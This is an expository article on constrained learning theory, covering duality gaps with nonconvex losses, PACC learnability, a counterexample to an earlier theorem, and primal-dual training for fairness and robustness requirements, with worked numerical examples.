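# Constrained learning theory with nonconvex losses: the work of Miguel Calvo-Fullana, Luiz Chamon and colleagues

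## Learning under requirements, and why constraints on the training sample are not enough

Constrained learning trains a model to minimise one expected loss while keeping other expected losses below set limits. A loss is a number that grows as the model does worse at something. Its expectation is its average over all the data the model will meet, but the person training the model sees only a sample of that data. A bank might want a credit model that makes as few errors as possible while treating men and women alike to within some tolerance. The maker of an image classifier might want high accuracy on clean photographs and tolerable accuracy on photographs altered by an attacker. The theory of constrained learning concerns what can be guaranteed from a sample and what training procedure to run on it.

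Luiz Chamon, Santiago Paternain, Miguel Calvo-Fullana and Alejandro Ribeiro worked out a general form of this theory at the University of Pennsylvania. *The empirical duality gap of constrained statistical learning* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2020), a short paper for a signal-processing conference, bounded the error for convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) losses. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) then recast the subject in terms of learning theory. In 2021 all four circulated a longer paper that did not require the losses to be convex, and *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* published it in 2023.

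The four have since dispersed. Chamon moved to École Polytechnique, near Paris, in January 2025, according to the University of Stuttgart's *Luiz Chamon joins École Polytechnique as a tenure-track assistant professor* (2024). In July 2024, when they were giving joint tutorials on the subject, Calvo-Fullana was at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Spain, Paternain was at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Ribeiro was still at Pennsylvania, according to the university's *Luiz Chamon to Deliver Tutorial on Constrained Learning at L4DC Conference* (2024).

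### The case for stating requirements outright

Chamon and Ribeiro begin with reports of failures, including Reuters on an Amazon recruiting tool that showed bias against women, ProPublica on risk scores in criminal sentencing, and a 2018 federal accident investigation. Engineers can guarantee a requirement by building it into the structure of the model, but Chamon and Ribeiro consider this impractical for modern systems because they are so large and opaque. More often, engineers add a penalty to the training objective. Chamon and Ribeiro prefer to write the requirement as a constraint, since people often state it that way to begin with.

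Later statements on safety keep this engineering view. In *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which concerns controllers for physical systems, Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain distinguish learning a safe policy from learning it safely, which would require the system to behave safely during training too. In *Keynote*, the abstract of a 2025 NeurIPS workshop talk, Chamon asks for "engineered intelligence that explicitly does what we want" instead of an intelligence that is supposed to emerge from data. Chamon and Ribeiro caution that a model that meets its constraints is not necessarily safe or fair, because people choose the constraints, and the policies behind that choice can themselves be a source of bias.

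Now for the problem itself. Write f for the model, x for an input and y for the correct answer, and suppose there are m requirements. The trainer wants to

minimise E₀[ℓ₀(f(x), y)] over the available models f,

subject to Eᵢ[ℓᵢ(f(x), y)] ≤ cᵢ for i = 1, …, m.

The loss ℓ₀ measures performance on the main task, each ℓᵢ measures how badly the model does on requirement i, and cᵢ is the limit on the expected value of ℓᵢ. Each expectation has its own distribution, so ℓ₀ can be averaged over all loan applicants and ℓ₁ over only the women among them. A model is feasible if it satisfies every constraint. P is the lowest objective value that any feasible model reaches.

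### What a fixed penalty can and cannot do

The usual practice is to pick a weight wᵢ ≥ 0 for each requirement in advance and minimise the sample average of ℓ₀ + w₁ℓ₁ + … + wₘℓₘ. Chamon and colleagues object that no simple relation connects the weights to the limits. The trainer therefore has to search for good weights by trial and error, and there may be none.

A made-up example with three models shows the difficulty. Model A has an error of 0.10 and an unfairness score of 0.30, model B has an error of 0.40 and an unfairness score of 0, and model C has an error of 0.32 and an unfairness score of 0.10. If the limit on unfairness is 0.10, C is the best choice, because A breaks the limit and B has a higher error than C. But no weight on unfairness gives C the lowest penalised total. A has the lowest total for any weight below 1, and B has the lowest for any weight above 1. At a weight of exactly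 1, A and B tie at 0.40 and C comes to 0.42.

With a single requirement, a heavy enough weight at least forces the choice of a feasible model, here B. With two requirements, there may be no weights that do so. Suppose three equally accurate models have scores of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on the two requirements, and both limits are 0.6. Only the last model is feasible, but under any positive weights one of the other two has a lower total.

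The authors also argue from generalisation, the step from the sample to the whole population. Classical theory guarantees that a penalised total which is low on the sample is also low in the population, but it doesn't guarantee this for the separate requirements. As the tie between A and B shows, the same total of 0.40 can come with an unfairness of 0.30 or of zero. This argument is narrower than it seems, because one can apply the classical bounds to each loss in turn, as Chamon and Ribeiro do in one of their own proofs. Each requirement's score then carries over to the population, but neither the bounds nor a penalty can ensure that the score was under its limit on the sample.

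The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy for acting from the rewards it collects. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple problem with several rewards in which no weighted sum of them produces the desired policy. Other researchers have since made the general case against penalties in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025), which cites Chamon and Ribeiro.

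### Multipliers and the duality gap

Optimisation theory has an old device that resembles a penalty but leaves the weights open. The Lagrangian is the objective plus each constraint's violation multiplied by a nonnegative weight:

L(f, μ) = E₀[ℓ₀] + μ₁(E₁[ℓ₁] − c₁) + … + μₘ(Eₘ[ℓₘ] − cₘ).

The weights μᵢ are called multipliers, or dual variables. For any fixed multipliers, one minimises L over the models without constraints. The dual problem is to choose the multipliers that make this minimum as large as possible. Its value cannot exceed P, because every bracket is zero or negative for a feasible model, so L is at most the model's true objective. The difference between P and the dual value is the duality gap.

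For the three models above, the Lagrangian is 0.10 + 0.20μ for A, 0.40 − 0.10μ for B, and 0.32 for C at every μ. The smallest of these values rises along A's line until μ = 1, where it reaches 0.30, and then falls along B's line. The dual value is therefore 0.30, and since P is 0.32, the duality gap is 0.02. At the best multiplier, μ = 1, A and B minimise the Lagrangian, but C does not.

There is no gap between the dual value and P if the objective and the constraints are all convex, the set of models contains every weighted average of its members, and some model satisfies the constraints with room to spare. A function is convex if the line segment joining any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. Under these conditions, each multiplier also measures how much the optimum would improve if the trainer relaxed the corresponding constraint a little.

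Modern learning problems are rarely convex, for two reasons. A neural network's output depends nonlinearly on its parameters, so even a convex loss is no longer convex in those parameters. Some losses are also nonconvex themselves, such as the one that is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a mistake. Without convexity, the gap is not guaranteed to be small in general, but the 2023 paper proves that it is small under certain conditions.

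### From PAC to PACC

With one loss and no constraints, the standard procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the training sample. A class of models is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if, for every tolerance ε and failure probability δ between 0 and 1, some sample size is enough to find, with probability 1 − δ, a model whose expected loss is within ε of the best in the class. The same sample size must work for every distribution the data might follow.

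In classification, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the models in the class can label in every possible way. When d is finite, ERM succeeds with a sample size proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε², because sample averages are then close to true expectations for all models in the class at once. The model with the lowest average loss on the sample therefore has an expected loss close to the lowest in the class.

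Chamon and Ribeiro extended the definition to problems with requirements. A class is PACC learnable, the extra C standing for "constrained", if enough samples from each distribution give, with probability 1 − δ, a model that meets two conditions together:

E₀[ℓ₀(f(x), y)] ≤ P + ε, so that it is nearly optimal, and

Eᵢ[ℓᵢ(f(x), y)] ≤ cᵢ + ε for every i, so that it is nearly feasible.

They also defined a weaker notion, near-PACC, for trainers who search a limited family of models, such as networks of a given size, instead of the full class they would like to search. Here the objective may reach P + ε₀ + ε. The extra term ε₀ is a fixed loss of optimality that more data does not remove. It affects only the objective, so the trainer keeps the guarantee on the requirements.

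The obvious procedure is empirical constrained risk minimisation (ECRM), which replaces every expectation in the objective and the constraints with its sample average and solves the resulting problem. Chamon and Ribeiro state in Theorem 1 that, if the losses are bounded, a class is PACC learnable if and only if it is PAC learnable, and that ECRM learns it with the same order of sample size as before. On this account, requirements do not make learning statistically harder. In their view, the remaining difficulty was computational, since for a neural network even finding parameters that satisfy the sampled constraints may be hard.

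### A two-model counterexample

The theorem is false as stated, and a small example in the 2023 paper is enough to show it. There are two candidate models, each a pair of numbers [θ₁, θ₂]. The model [1, 1] has a true expected loss of 1/16 and the model [1, 0] has a true expected loss of 1/8. The constraints depend on a random quantity τ, uniform between −1/2 and 1/2. If τ̄ is the average of τ over the sample, the sampled constraints amount to

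θ₂ ≤ 1 − τ̄θ₁ and θ₂ ≤ 1 + τ̄θ₁.

The true mean of τ is zero. With zero in place of τ̄, both constraints reduce to θ₂ ≤ 1, which both models satisfy. So the right answer is [1, 1], and P = 1/16. However, [1, 1] satisfies the true constraints with equality.

On an actual sample, τ̄ is almost never exactly zero. If τ̄ = 0.01, the constraint θ₂ ≤ 1 − τ̄θ₁ requires θ₂ ≤ 0.99 when θ₁ = 1, so [1, 1] fails. If τ̄ = −0.01, the constraint θ₂ ≤ 1 + τ̄θ₁ excludes [1, 1] in the same way. The model [1, 0] satisfies both constraints in either case. ECRM therefore returns [1, 0] with probability one, at twice the loss of the best model. A larger sample does not help, because τ̄ gets closer to zero but does not reach it. Without the constraints, ERM solves the same problem given enough data.

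The problem remains when each requirement has its own sample, as the general theory allows. Suppose the two constraints use independent averages τ̄₁ and τ̄₂, so that [1, 1] satisfies both only if τ̄₁ ≤ 0 and τ̄₂ ≥ 0. Each average is symmetric about zero, so each of these events has probability 1/2, and by independence both occur with probability 1/4. The sampled constraints therefore still exclude the better model with probability 3/4, at every sample size.

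The example also satisfies the hypotheses of the 2020 theorem, because the losses are bounded and a class of two models has a finite VC dimension. With ε = 1/32, the 2020 definition allows a loss of at most 1/16 + 1/32 = 3/32, but ECRM gives a loss of 1/8.

The proof goes wrong where Chamon and Ribeiro derive near-optimality "immediately" from the closeness of sample averages to expectations. That closeness shows that the model ECRM picks has a true loss close to its sample loss. Near-optimality for P also requires that the best model for P, or one nearly as good, be among the candidates ECRM compares. This is always true in ERM, but in ECRM the sampled constraints can exclude those models. This happens easily when the best model lies exactly at a constraint's limit, as it usually does under a demanding requirement. The feasibility half of the theorem still holds, because any model ECRM returns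 satisfies the sampled constraints and therefore satisfies the true ones to within ε.

### Loosening the limits, and the change of definition

A natural fix is to loosen the sampled limits from cᵢ to cᵢ + ξ for some small ξ > 0. In the example, [1, 1] then remains feasible whenever τ̄ lies within ξ of zero. With 1,000 samples and ξ = 0.05, the probability that it is infeasible is at most 1/30 by Chebyshev's inequality, and the true probability is far smaller.

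Under the 2020 definition, this repair works in general. If the sample is large enough that all averages are within ε/2 of their expectations, and ξ = ε/2, then the truly best model passes the loosened constraints. The model that the loosened rule selects therefore has a true loss of at most P + ε and exceeds no limit by more than ε. So PAC and PACC learnability are still equivalent in the 2020 sense, but the claim that plain ECRM achieves this is false.

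The 2023 paper uses a stricter definition. The expected loss must lie within ε of P on both sides, whereas the 2020 version only limited how far it could exceed P. (For near-PACC, the two-sided margin is ε₀ + ε.) No feasible model can have a loss below P, so a model whose loss is well below P must violate a constraint, even if only slightly. The paper gives a similar reason against loosening the limits, which may admit models with a lower objective that the true constraints exclude. It adds that good estimates of ξ are seldom available. If the trainer leaves the limits unchanged, however, strict requirements can make the sampled problem infeasible even when the true one has a solution.

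The two-sided definition is considerably stronger than the 2020 one. Suppose we add to models A, B and C a fourth with an error of 0.12 and an unfairness of either exactly 0.10 or 0.1001. If its unfairness is 0.10, the fourth model is feasible and P is 0.12. If it is 0.1001, the model is infeasible and P is 0.32. A trainer who picks the fourth model satisfies the 2020 definition in both cases, for any ε of at least 0.0001. To satisfy the two-sided definition with a tolerance of, say, 0.05, the trainer has to know which case holds, but the difference between the cases can be made too small for any sample size fixed in advance to reveal. Guaranteeing the two-sided definition therefore requires a further condition that keeps the optimum from jumping when a limit moves slightly.

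The four authors say little about the revision. When discussing their example, they state that ECRM may not be a PACC learner even when the class is PAC learnable. This contradicts the earlier theorem, but they do not mention that theorem there or explain why the definition became two-sided. The abstract of Chamon and Ribeiro's paper still contains the original claim. The four authors abandon ECRM as a learning rule and instead work with the dual of the sampled problem, in which the trainer never has to decide which models satisfy the sampled constraints.

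## Why nonconvex losses can still leave almost no duality gap

The dual of the sampled problem is useful only if its value lies close to P, the true optimum. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, the longer paper that reached its journal in 2023, bound the difference in their Theorem 1. Write D̂ for the value of the sampled dual. With high probability,

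|P − D̂| ≤ (1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ).

Here ν is the error from searching only a limited family of models, ζ is the sampling error, M limits how fast the losses change with the model's output, and Δ is the total size of the multipliers. The bound contains no term for the nonconvexity of the losses. The proof first enlarges the problem to one over functions, where the duality gap is zero. It then accounts for the error introduced by returning to models with finitely many parameters, and then to finite data.

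### Splicing two functions

The enlarged problem keeps the losses and the limits but lets the trainer choose any function in the closed convex hull of the models, which contains all weighted averages of models and the limits of such averages. If the losses are convex, this is a convex problem, and the classical theory gives a zero gap. For nonconvex losses, the authors need four conditions:

- There are finitely many possible labels y, as in classification.
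- Among the inputs with a given label, no single input carries positive probability.
- The class of functions is decomposable. If it contains f and g, it also contains the function that equals f on any chosen part of the input space and g on the rest.
- Some function in the class satisfies every constraint with room to spare.

Suppose f has an objective loss of 0.1 and a constraint loss of 0.4, g has losses of 0.3 and 0.0, and the limit on the constraint loss is 0.2. If f and g are the only choices, only g is feasible, so P is 0.3. The Lagrangian is 0.1 + 0.2μ for f and 0.3 − 0.2μ for g. The lines cross at μ = 0.5, so the dual value is 0.2 and the gap is 0.1.

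The proof splices f and g, using f on one half of the input space and g on the other. Averaging their outputs instead may not help, because a nonconvex loss can be high at the average even when it is low at both outputs. If each half accounts for half of each function's losses, the splice has losses of (0.2, 0.2), so it is feasible and its objective equals the old dual value. If the losses are also spread evenly over the inputs, every splice of f and g has a Lagrangian of 0.2 at μ = 0.5, so the dual value stays at 0.2 and the duality gap is zero.

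A suitable half must divide several quantities evenly at once, so its existence needs proof. With two functions, two losses and two labels, there are eight quantities, one for each combination. Each region of the input space contributes some amount to each quantity, so each region has a list of eight numbers. By Lyapunov's convexity theorem, the lists from all possible regions form a convex set if no single input has positive probability. This set contains the list of zeros, from the empty region, and the list of full totals, from the whole space. It therefore contains every point between them, so for any weight λ between 0 and 1, including λ = 1/2, some region gives exactly the share λ of every total.

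If we use f on that region and g elsewhere, each expected loss of the combined function is the weighted average of the corresponding expected losses of f and g. This holds whether or not the losses are convex, because at each input the combined function outputs exactly what f or g would. Choosing randomly between f and g at each input, with the same weights, would give the same averages, but the combined function is deterministic.

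The attainable loss vectors therefore form a convex set. A vector is attainable if some function does at least as well in every entry. Consider the vector whose objective entry is the optimum and whose other entries are the limits cᵢ. It cannot lie in the interior of this set, because then some function would meet the same limits with a lower objective. The supporting hyperplane theorem then gives a hyperplane that passes through this vector and has the whole set on one side. The hyperplane's coefficients, scaled so that the objective has weight 1, are the multipliers. In the example, the hyperplane is the line on which the objective loss plus 0.5 times the constraint loss equals 0.3, so the multiplier is 0.5. The loss vectors of f, g and their splice all lie on this line.

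The coefficients cannot be negative, because the set extends without bound towards higher losses. The scaling also requires the objective's coefficient to be nonzero, which the proof shows using strict feasibility. If that coefficient were zero, the weighted sum of constraint losses would be at least the weighted sum of the limits for every attainable vector, but it is smaller for the strictly feasible function. With the resulting multipliers, the Lagrangian never falls below the optimum, so the dual value equals the optimum.

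The splice fails if all the probability is on one input. A region either contains that input or does not, so every splice behaves like f or like g. The vector (0.2, 0.2) cannot be achieved, so P stays at 0.3 and the gap stays at 0.1. Real data can come close to this case. In a table that describes people by a few categories, many people share the same entry, and a deterministic model has to give them all the same prediction. If each shared entry has only a tiny probability, regions can still divide the losses almost evenly and the gap should be small, but the theorem does not cover that case.

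For regression, where y is continuous, Chamon and colleagues add a continuity assumption, divide a bounded range of y into ever finer intervals, and treat each interval as a label. They need to do this because a continuous y makes the list of quantities infinite, and Lyapunov's theorem can fail for infinite lists. Kalogerias (2023), in *Strong Duality Relations in Nonconvex Risk-Constrained Learning*, uses J. J. Uhl's extension of the theorem to handle classification and regression in one argument, and drops some of the restrictive assumptions.

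### Back to models and data

The trainer can search only a family of models, such as networks of a given size. The greatest average distance from a function in the hull to the nearest model is ν. The losses are M-Lipschitz, so changing the model's output by some amount changes a loss by at most M times that amount. Replacing a function in the hull with its nearest model therefore changes each expected loss by at most Mν.

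This could push a function that just meets its limits over them. The proof avoids this by first tightening every limit from cᵢ to cᵢ − Mν and solving the problem over functions with the tighter limits. The model nearest to the solution then meets the original limits, and its objective is at most Mν higher. Tightening has a price too, which is at most Mν times the sum of the multipliers. If D is the dual value for the models, still with true expectations, the two costs together give

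P − (1 + sum of multipliers) · Mν ≤ D ≤ P.

With finite data, the sample average differs from the expectation by at most ζ for every loss and every model at once. At any fixed multipliers, the sampled Lagrangian therefore differs from the true one by at most (1 + sum of multipliers) · ζ. Their minima over the models, and hence D and D̂, differ by no more than that. Adding the two errors gives Theorem 1.

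For classes of bounded complexity, ζ falls as 1/√N with the number of samples N, apart from a logarithmic factor. One version in the paper, for a class of VC dimension d and losses between 0 and B, is

ζ = B · √([1 + log(4(2N)ᵈ/δ)] / N).

The bound then holds with probability 1 − (3m + 2)δ for m requirements. With B = 1, a single requirement and a VC dimension of only 10, reducing the sampling error to 0.02 at 95 per cent confidence requires about 354,000 examples from each distribution. The distribution with the fewest examples determines ζ, so a requirement on a small minority group can dominate the bound.

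The authors call the order of these steps crucial. If they had replaced expectations with averages while still working over functions, the hull would have had to generalise from samples, but it generally has an infinite VC dimension even when the models have a finite one. The splice would also have failed, because a training sample puts all its weight on finitely many inputs. If they had restricted the problem to models first, they would have faced a nonconvex problem with no reason for a zero gap. Instead, they introduce samples only once the problem, at any given multipliers, is to minimise one unconstrained loss over the models, which ordinary learning theory covers.

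### How large the bound is

The multipliers depend on the data, so the bound would be of little use if they grew with the sample. Strict feasibility prevents this. Suppose that every constraint loss of some model is at least ξ below its limit. At multipliers μ, the model's Lagrangian is at most B − ξ(μ₁ + … + μₘ), so the minimum of the Lagrangian is too. The best dual value is at least the value at μ = 0, which is nonnegative. Hence the best multipliers sum to at most B/ξ, and Δ ≤ B/ξ. The theorem assumes a margin of ξ on the sample and ξ + Mν in the population.

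As an invented example, let B = 1, ξ = 0.1, M = 1, ν = 0.01 and ζ = 0.02. Then Δ can be as large as 10, and the bound is 11 × 0.03 = 0.33, a third of the losses' range of 0 to 1. With unlimited data, ζ vanishes and the bound falls to 0.11. If the margin ξ is 0.01 instead, the original errors give a bound of 3.03, which guarantees nothing because the losses never exceed 1.

The ratio B/ξ is a worst case, and the actual multipliers may be much smaller. If they sum to 0.5, the same errors give 0.045. Δ is small when meeting the requirements barely reduces performance. Chamon and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off. A richer family of models lowers ν but raises ζ, and looser requirements lower Δ. They suggest both simpler models and looser requirements when data are scarce.

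### A class that must be both large and small

Decomposable classes are very large because the region used in a splice can have any shape. A class that contains the constants 0 and 1 must therefore contain every pattern of zeros and ones over the input space. *Strong Duality in Risk-Constrained Nonconvex Functional Programming* (2022) noted that decomposability rules out restricting the class to continuous or smooth functions. Generalisation, however, requires a class too simple to fit arbitrary patterns. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias treat this conflict as the central problem of the theory in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026).

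The 2023 theorem deals with this by requiring decomposability only of the hull and simplicity only of the models. The distance between the two is ν. More data does not reduce ν, so the paper claims only near-PACC learnability, with the fixed loss ε₀ proportional to Mν.

For ordinary neural networks, this compromise does not work as stated. The proof takes the parameters from a closed and bounded set. Networks of a fixed size with bounded weights and the usual activation functions cannot change faster than some common rate, and neither can their averages or the limits of those averages. A splice can jump from 0 to 1 at the edge of a region. The hull of such networks is therefore not decomposable, and the nonconvex half of the theorem does not apply to them. (The convex half never needed decomposability.)

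Replacing the hull with a larger, decomposable class, such as all functions with values between 0 and 1, would make ν large. That class includes a checkerboard of zeros and ones whose squares are so small that the network's output hardly changes from one square to the next. If the output is p, the error is p on the zeros and 1 − p on the ones, which averages to 1/2. So ν is at least 1/2, and with M = 1 the bound exceeds 1 whenever Δ exceeds 1.

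The proof needs a nearby model for only one function, the solution of the problem with tightened limits. If a network can approximate that function well, the same steps work with a small ν. The argument therefore supports the conclusion that the gap is small when the best unrestricted function is simple enough for the network to approximate. Whether it is simple enough depends on the task. Lyapunov's theorem can't settle this, because it guarantees that a suitable region exists but doesn't determine its shape.

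The margin ξ causes a separate difficulty because it depends on the unknown distributions. When the margin is small, halving it doubles the worst-case Δ, so ζ must be half as large, which takes about four times as many samples. But near-PACC requires one sample size that works for every distribution. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that the earlier PAC-type results hold only distribution by distribution, even where the definitions require more. For a class of bounded complexity, one can recover a common sample size by admitting only distributions whose margin is at least some stated value, but a trainer could seldom check this condition.

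### Learning in a kernel space that grows with the sample

In August 2026, Rahimi and colleagues proposed resolving the conflict by using one class of functions for the population problem and another for training. They pose the population problem over a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which consists of weighted sums of a fixed similarity function (the kernel) centred at different points, and limits of such sums. Each function in the space has a norm, which is large if the function varies sharply. With a Gaussian kernel, the space is not decomposable, but it is dense in a decomposable class, so functions in the space can approximate any function in that class as closely as one likes, on average.

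The kernel space is dense in the larger class and the expected losses change continuously with the function, so replacing any function in the larger class with a suitable kernel function changes the losses by an arbitrarily small amount. The Lagrangian therefore has the same infimum over both classes for every choice of multipliers. Since the duality gap is zero over the larger class by the Lyapunov argument, it is also zero over the kernel space, with no leftover term in ν. The result still requires bounded Lipschitz losses, strict feasibility and an input distribution in which no single input has positive probability, but the labels can be continuous.

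For training, they search only the kernel functions whose norm is at most Q. The sampling error over this ball is of order Q/√n for n samples. They let Q grow with n, but more slowly than √n, for example as n^(1/4). Going from 10,000 to 100 million samples then raises Q from 10 to 100 and lowers Q/√n from 0.1 to 0.01. The ball eventually contains any given kernel function, and the sampling error still goes to zero.

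They also have to show that the ball is large enough at some finite Q. They introduce the Tikhonov complexity, the smallest norm a function can have while bringing the Lagrangian within ε of its lowest value, and prove that a single finite bound on it holds for all the relevant multipliers and sample sizes. Once Q exceeds that bound, restricting functions to the ball raises the Lagrangian's lowest value by at most ε. The optimal value is then exactly learnable, meaning that for any tolerance, and with any desired confidence, the sampled dual value comes within that tolerance of P once there are enough samples. The proof does not assume that any function attains the optimum.

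The drawback is the number of samples needed. The general proof shows that a sufficient number exists but gives no formula for it. To derive one, Rahimi and colleagues assume a source condition, which limits how fast the norm must grow as the Lagrangian approaches its minimum. When the condition is strong enough, the sufficient sample size for a tolerance ε grows as 1/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. Making the tolerance ten times smaller then multiplies the sample size by about 10,000, compared with 100 at the usual 1/ε² rate.

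The constants also make the sufficient sample size very large. In another invented example, the losses lie between −1 and 1 after subtracting the limits, the Lipschitz constant is 1, and the margin and tolerance are both 0.1. Even with the theorem's unspecified constant at its smallest allowed value, one term in the sufficient sample size is 1,640⁴, or about seven trillion. Fewer samples may well be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

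Rahimi and colleagues prove that no single sample size is enough for all distributions either, even in problems without constraints. This is because a kernel space that can approximate every function contains patterns too intricate for any sample size fixed in advance. Setting a minimum for ξ does not solve this problem, as it could for a class of bounded complexity. They therefore adopt universal learnability, in which each set of distributions has its own sufficient sample size. Under these assumptions they learn the optimal value, but they need a further assumption to determine whether the trained model satisfies its constraints.

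## Getting a model that meets the constraints from the dual problem

The value of the sampled dual lies close to the optimum P under the conditions above, but a trainer needs a model. Chamon and colleagues solve the dual with a primal-dual algorithm, which works on the model (the primal variable) and the multipliers in turn. It starts with every multiplier at zero and repeats three steps:

1. Train a model on the weighted loss, that is, the sampled Lagrangian at the current multipliers.
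2. Measure each constraint's excess, which is the model's average loss on that requirement minus the limit.
3. Add η times the excess to the constraint's multiplier, where η is a fixed step size. If the result is negative, set the multiplier to zero.

A broken limit raises its multiplier, so the next round of training gives that requirement more weight. Slack lowers the multiplier again.

In the first example, model A has an error of 0.10 and an unfairness of 0.30, model B has 0.40 and 0, and model C has 0.32 and 0.10. The limit on unfairness is 0.10. With a step size of 3, the algorithm runs on these three models as follows.

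| Round | Multiplier | Lagrangian of A | of B | of C | Model trained | Excess | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.32 | A | +0.20 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.32 | A | +0.20 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.32 | B | −0.10 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | A | +0.20 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.32 | B | −0.10 | 1.2 |

Round 6 starts from the same multiplier as round 3, so the algorithm cycles through B, A and B forever. It never trains C, the right answer, because no multiplier gives C the lowest Lagrangian. A smaller step size would keep the multiplier closer to 1, but training would still switch between A and B.

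The multipliers are easy to optimise. For a fixed model, the Lagrangian is linear in the multipliers. The dual function is the minimum of these linear functions over all models, so it is concave however irregular the losses are. Any local maximum is therefore a global one, and the excesses from step 2 give an uphill direction.

Only step 1 is nonconvex. The theorems assume that training brings the Lagrangian to within some ρ of its lowest possible value. To support this assumption, Chamon and colleagues cite evidence that stochastic gradient descent finds good minima for neural networks. They also note that the step is no harder than ordinary training with a penalty.

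Training to a near-minimum in every round takes a lot of computation, so practitioners usually update the multipliers once per epoch (one pass through the training data) without waiting for training to converge. Chamon and colleagues do this in their robustness experiments and report good results, but they state that their convergence guarantees no longer hold in this case.

### What the three theorems guarantee

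Theorem 1 bounds the distance from P to the sampled dual value. It also implies that, at the best multipliers, some minimiser of the Lagrangian exceeds no limit by more than the sampling error. In the example, A and B both minimise the Lagrangian at a multiplier of 1, but only B is feasible, and training may just as well return A. B is also well short of optimal, with an error of 0.40 against 0.32 for C. It still minimises the Lagrangian because its slack in the constraint offsets its higher error.

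With two requirements, there may be no model that both minimises the Lagrangian at the best multipliers and meets the requirements. Suppose models U and V have zero error and scores of (0, 1) and (1, 0) on the requirements, W has an error of 0.5 and scores of (0, 0), and both limits are 0.9. When both multipliers are zero, the minimum of the Lagrangian is 0. Any other multipliers give U or V a negative Lagrangian, so zero multipliers are best. Only U and V minimise the Lagrangian at those multipliers, and each exceeds one limit by 0.1.

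This example is consistent with the theorem's hypotheses, even in the convex case. Let U, V and W output the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.5) for every input. The error is the size of the second coordinate, and the two scores are the amounts by which the first coordinate exceeds 1 and falls short of 1. So the theorem's feasibility claim fails as stated when there are several constraints. An equal mix of U and V does satisfy both limits, but optimal multipliers guarantee only that some such mix exists.

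Theorem 2 concerns the last round. If the step size is at most 2ζ/(mB²) and the algorithm runs for a prescribed number of rounds, then the Lagrangian of the final model at the final multipliers differs from P by at most

ρ + (2 + Δ)(Mν + ζ).

This estimates the optimal value but does not bound the final model's error or excesses. The theorem also requires many rounds of training. With one requirement, B = 1, ζ = 0.02, Mν = 0.01 and a best multiplier of 0.5, the step size can be at most 0.04 and the theorem prescribes 314 rounds. As Chamon and colleagues acknowledge, people can seldom estimate these constants, so in practice they choose the step size and number of rounds by trial and error.

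Theorem 3 covers a model drawn uniformly at random from all T rounds. Its expected objective is at most P plus the same error as in Theorem 2, and its expected loss on requirement i is at most

cᵢ + ζᵢ + 2C/(ηT),

where C is a constant that bounds the multipliers. The last term comes from the update rule. Each round adds at least η times the excess to the multiplier, so the average excess over T rounds is at most the final multiplier divided by ηT. In the table, the multiplier after five rounds is 1.2, which gives 1.2/15 = 0.08. The average unfairness of the five models is indeed 0.18, or 0.08 over the limit. If the multiplier stays bounded, this average excess vanishes as the rounds go on.

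None of these theorems gives a guarantee for the last model trained. Optimisation theorists call this difficulty primal recovery, and it affects dual methods in general. A trainer can test saved models on fresh data and keep one that meets the constraints, but the test doesn't show whether that model is optimal. In the example, this test would select B.

### Drawing the model at random

Two earlier papers on fairness, *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) and *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter and colleagues, 2019), produced randomised classifiers, which choose among several models at random. Expected losses are linear in the probabilities of choosing each model, so optimising those probabilities is a linear program, which has no duality gap.

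Chamon and colleagues present their zero-gap result, which rests on splicing, as an alternative to the lottery. However, splicing only proves that a good deterministic function exists, and the algorithm does not construct that function. The guarantee in Theorem 3 is also for a lottery, and its bounds hold even when the gap is large, because the dual value never exceeds P.

Over one cycle of the example, the lottery picks A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. Its expected error is 0.30 and its expected unfairness is 0.10, so it meets the limit on average and has a lower error than C. But if the bank draws one model and keeps it, it has a one in three chance of deploying A, whose unfairness is 0.30. If it draws a new model for each applicant, two people with identical files can get different answers.

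In *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) add that the operator must store a growing collection of models and that randomisation makes decisions harder to explain. If the problem is convex, one can average the models instead.

### When any minimiser will do

Elenter and colleagues measured how often the problem arises. They trained a network to predict reoffending on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, and limited how much its predictions could change on average when someone's recorded gender or race changed. After accuracy had settled, each constraint but one was violated on 30 to 45 per cent of iterations, and at least one was violated on 85 per cent (82 per cent in their poster). Stopping at an arbitrary iteration would therefore usually give a model that violates at least one constraint.

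Researchers had nevertheless found that the last model often works well. To explain this, Elenter and colleagues compare the trained model with the ideal solution over a convex class of functions. They assume that the losses are convex in the model's output and that the objective is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at no less than some fixed rate s. Two different functions then cannot both minimize the Lagrangian, because their average would have a lower value. This rules out the switching between A and B over the convex class, and a rich enough family of models should keep most of this stability.

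Their Theorem 3.1 covers every minimiser of the Lagrangian at the best multipliers. Each of its constraint values differs from that of the ideal solution by at most

M · [1 + (M/σ)(β/s)(1 + Δ)] · √(2m(Mν/s)(1 + sum of multipliers)).

β limits how fast the slopes of the losses change, and σ measures how independently the constraints respond to changes in the function. The ideal solution meets the constraints, so this also bounds any constraint violation.

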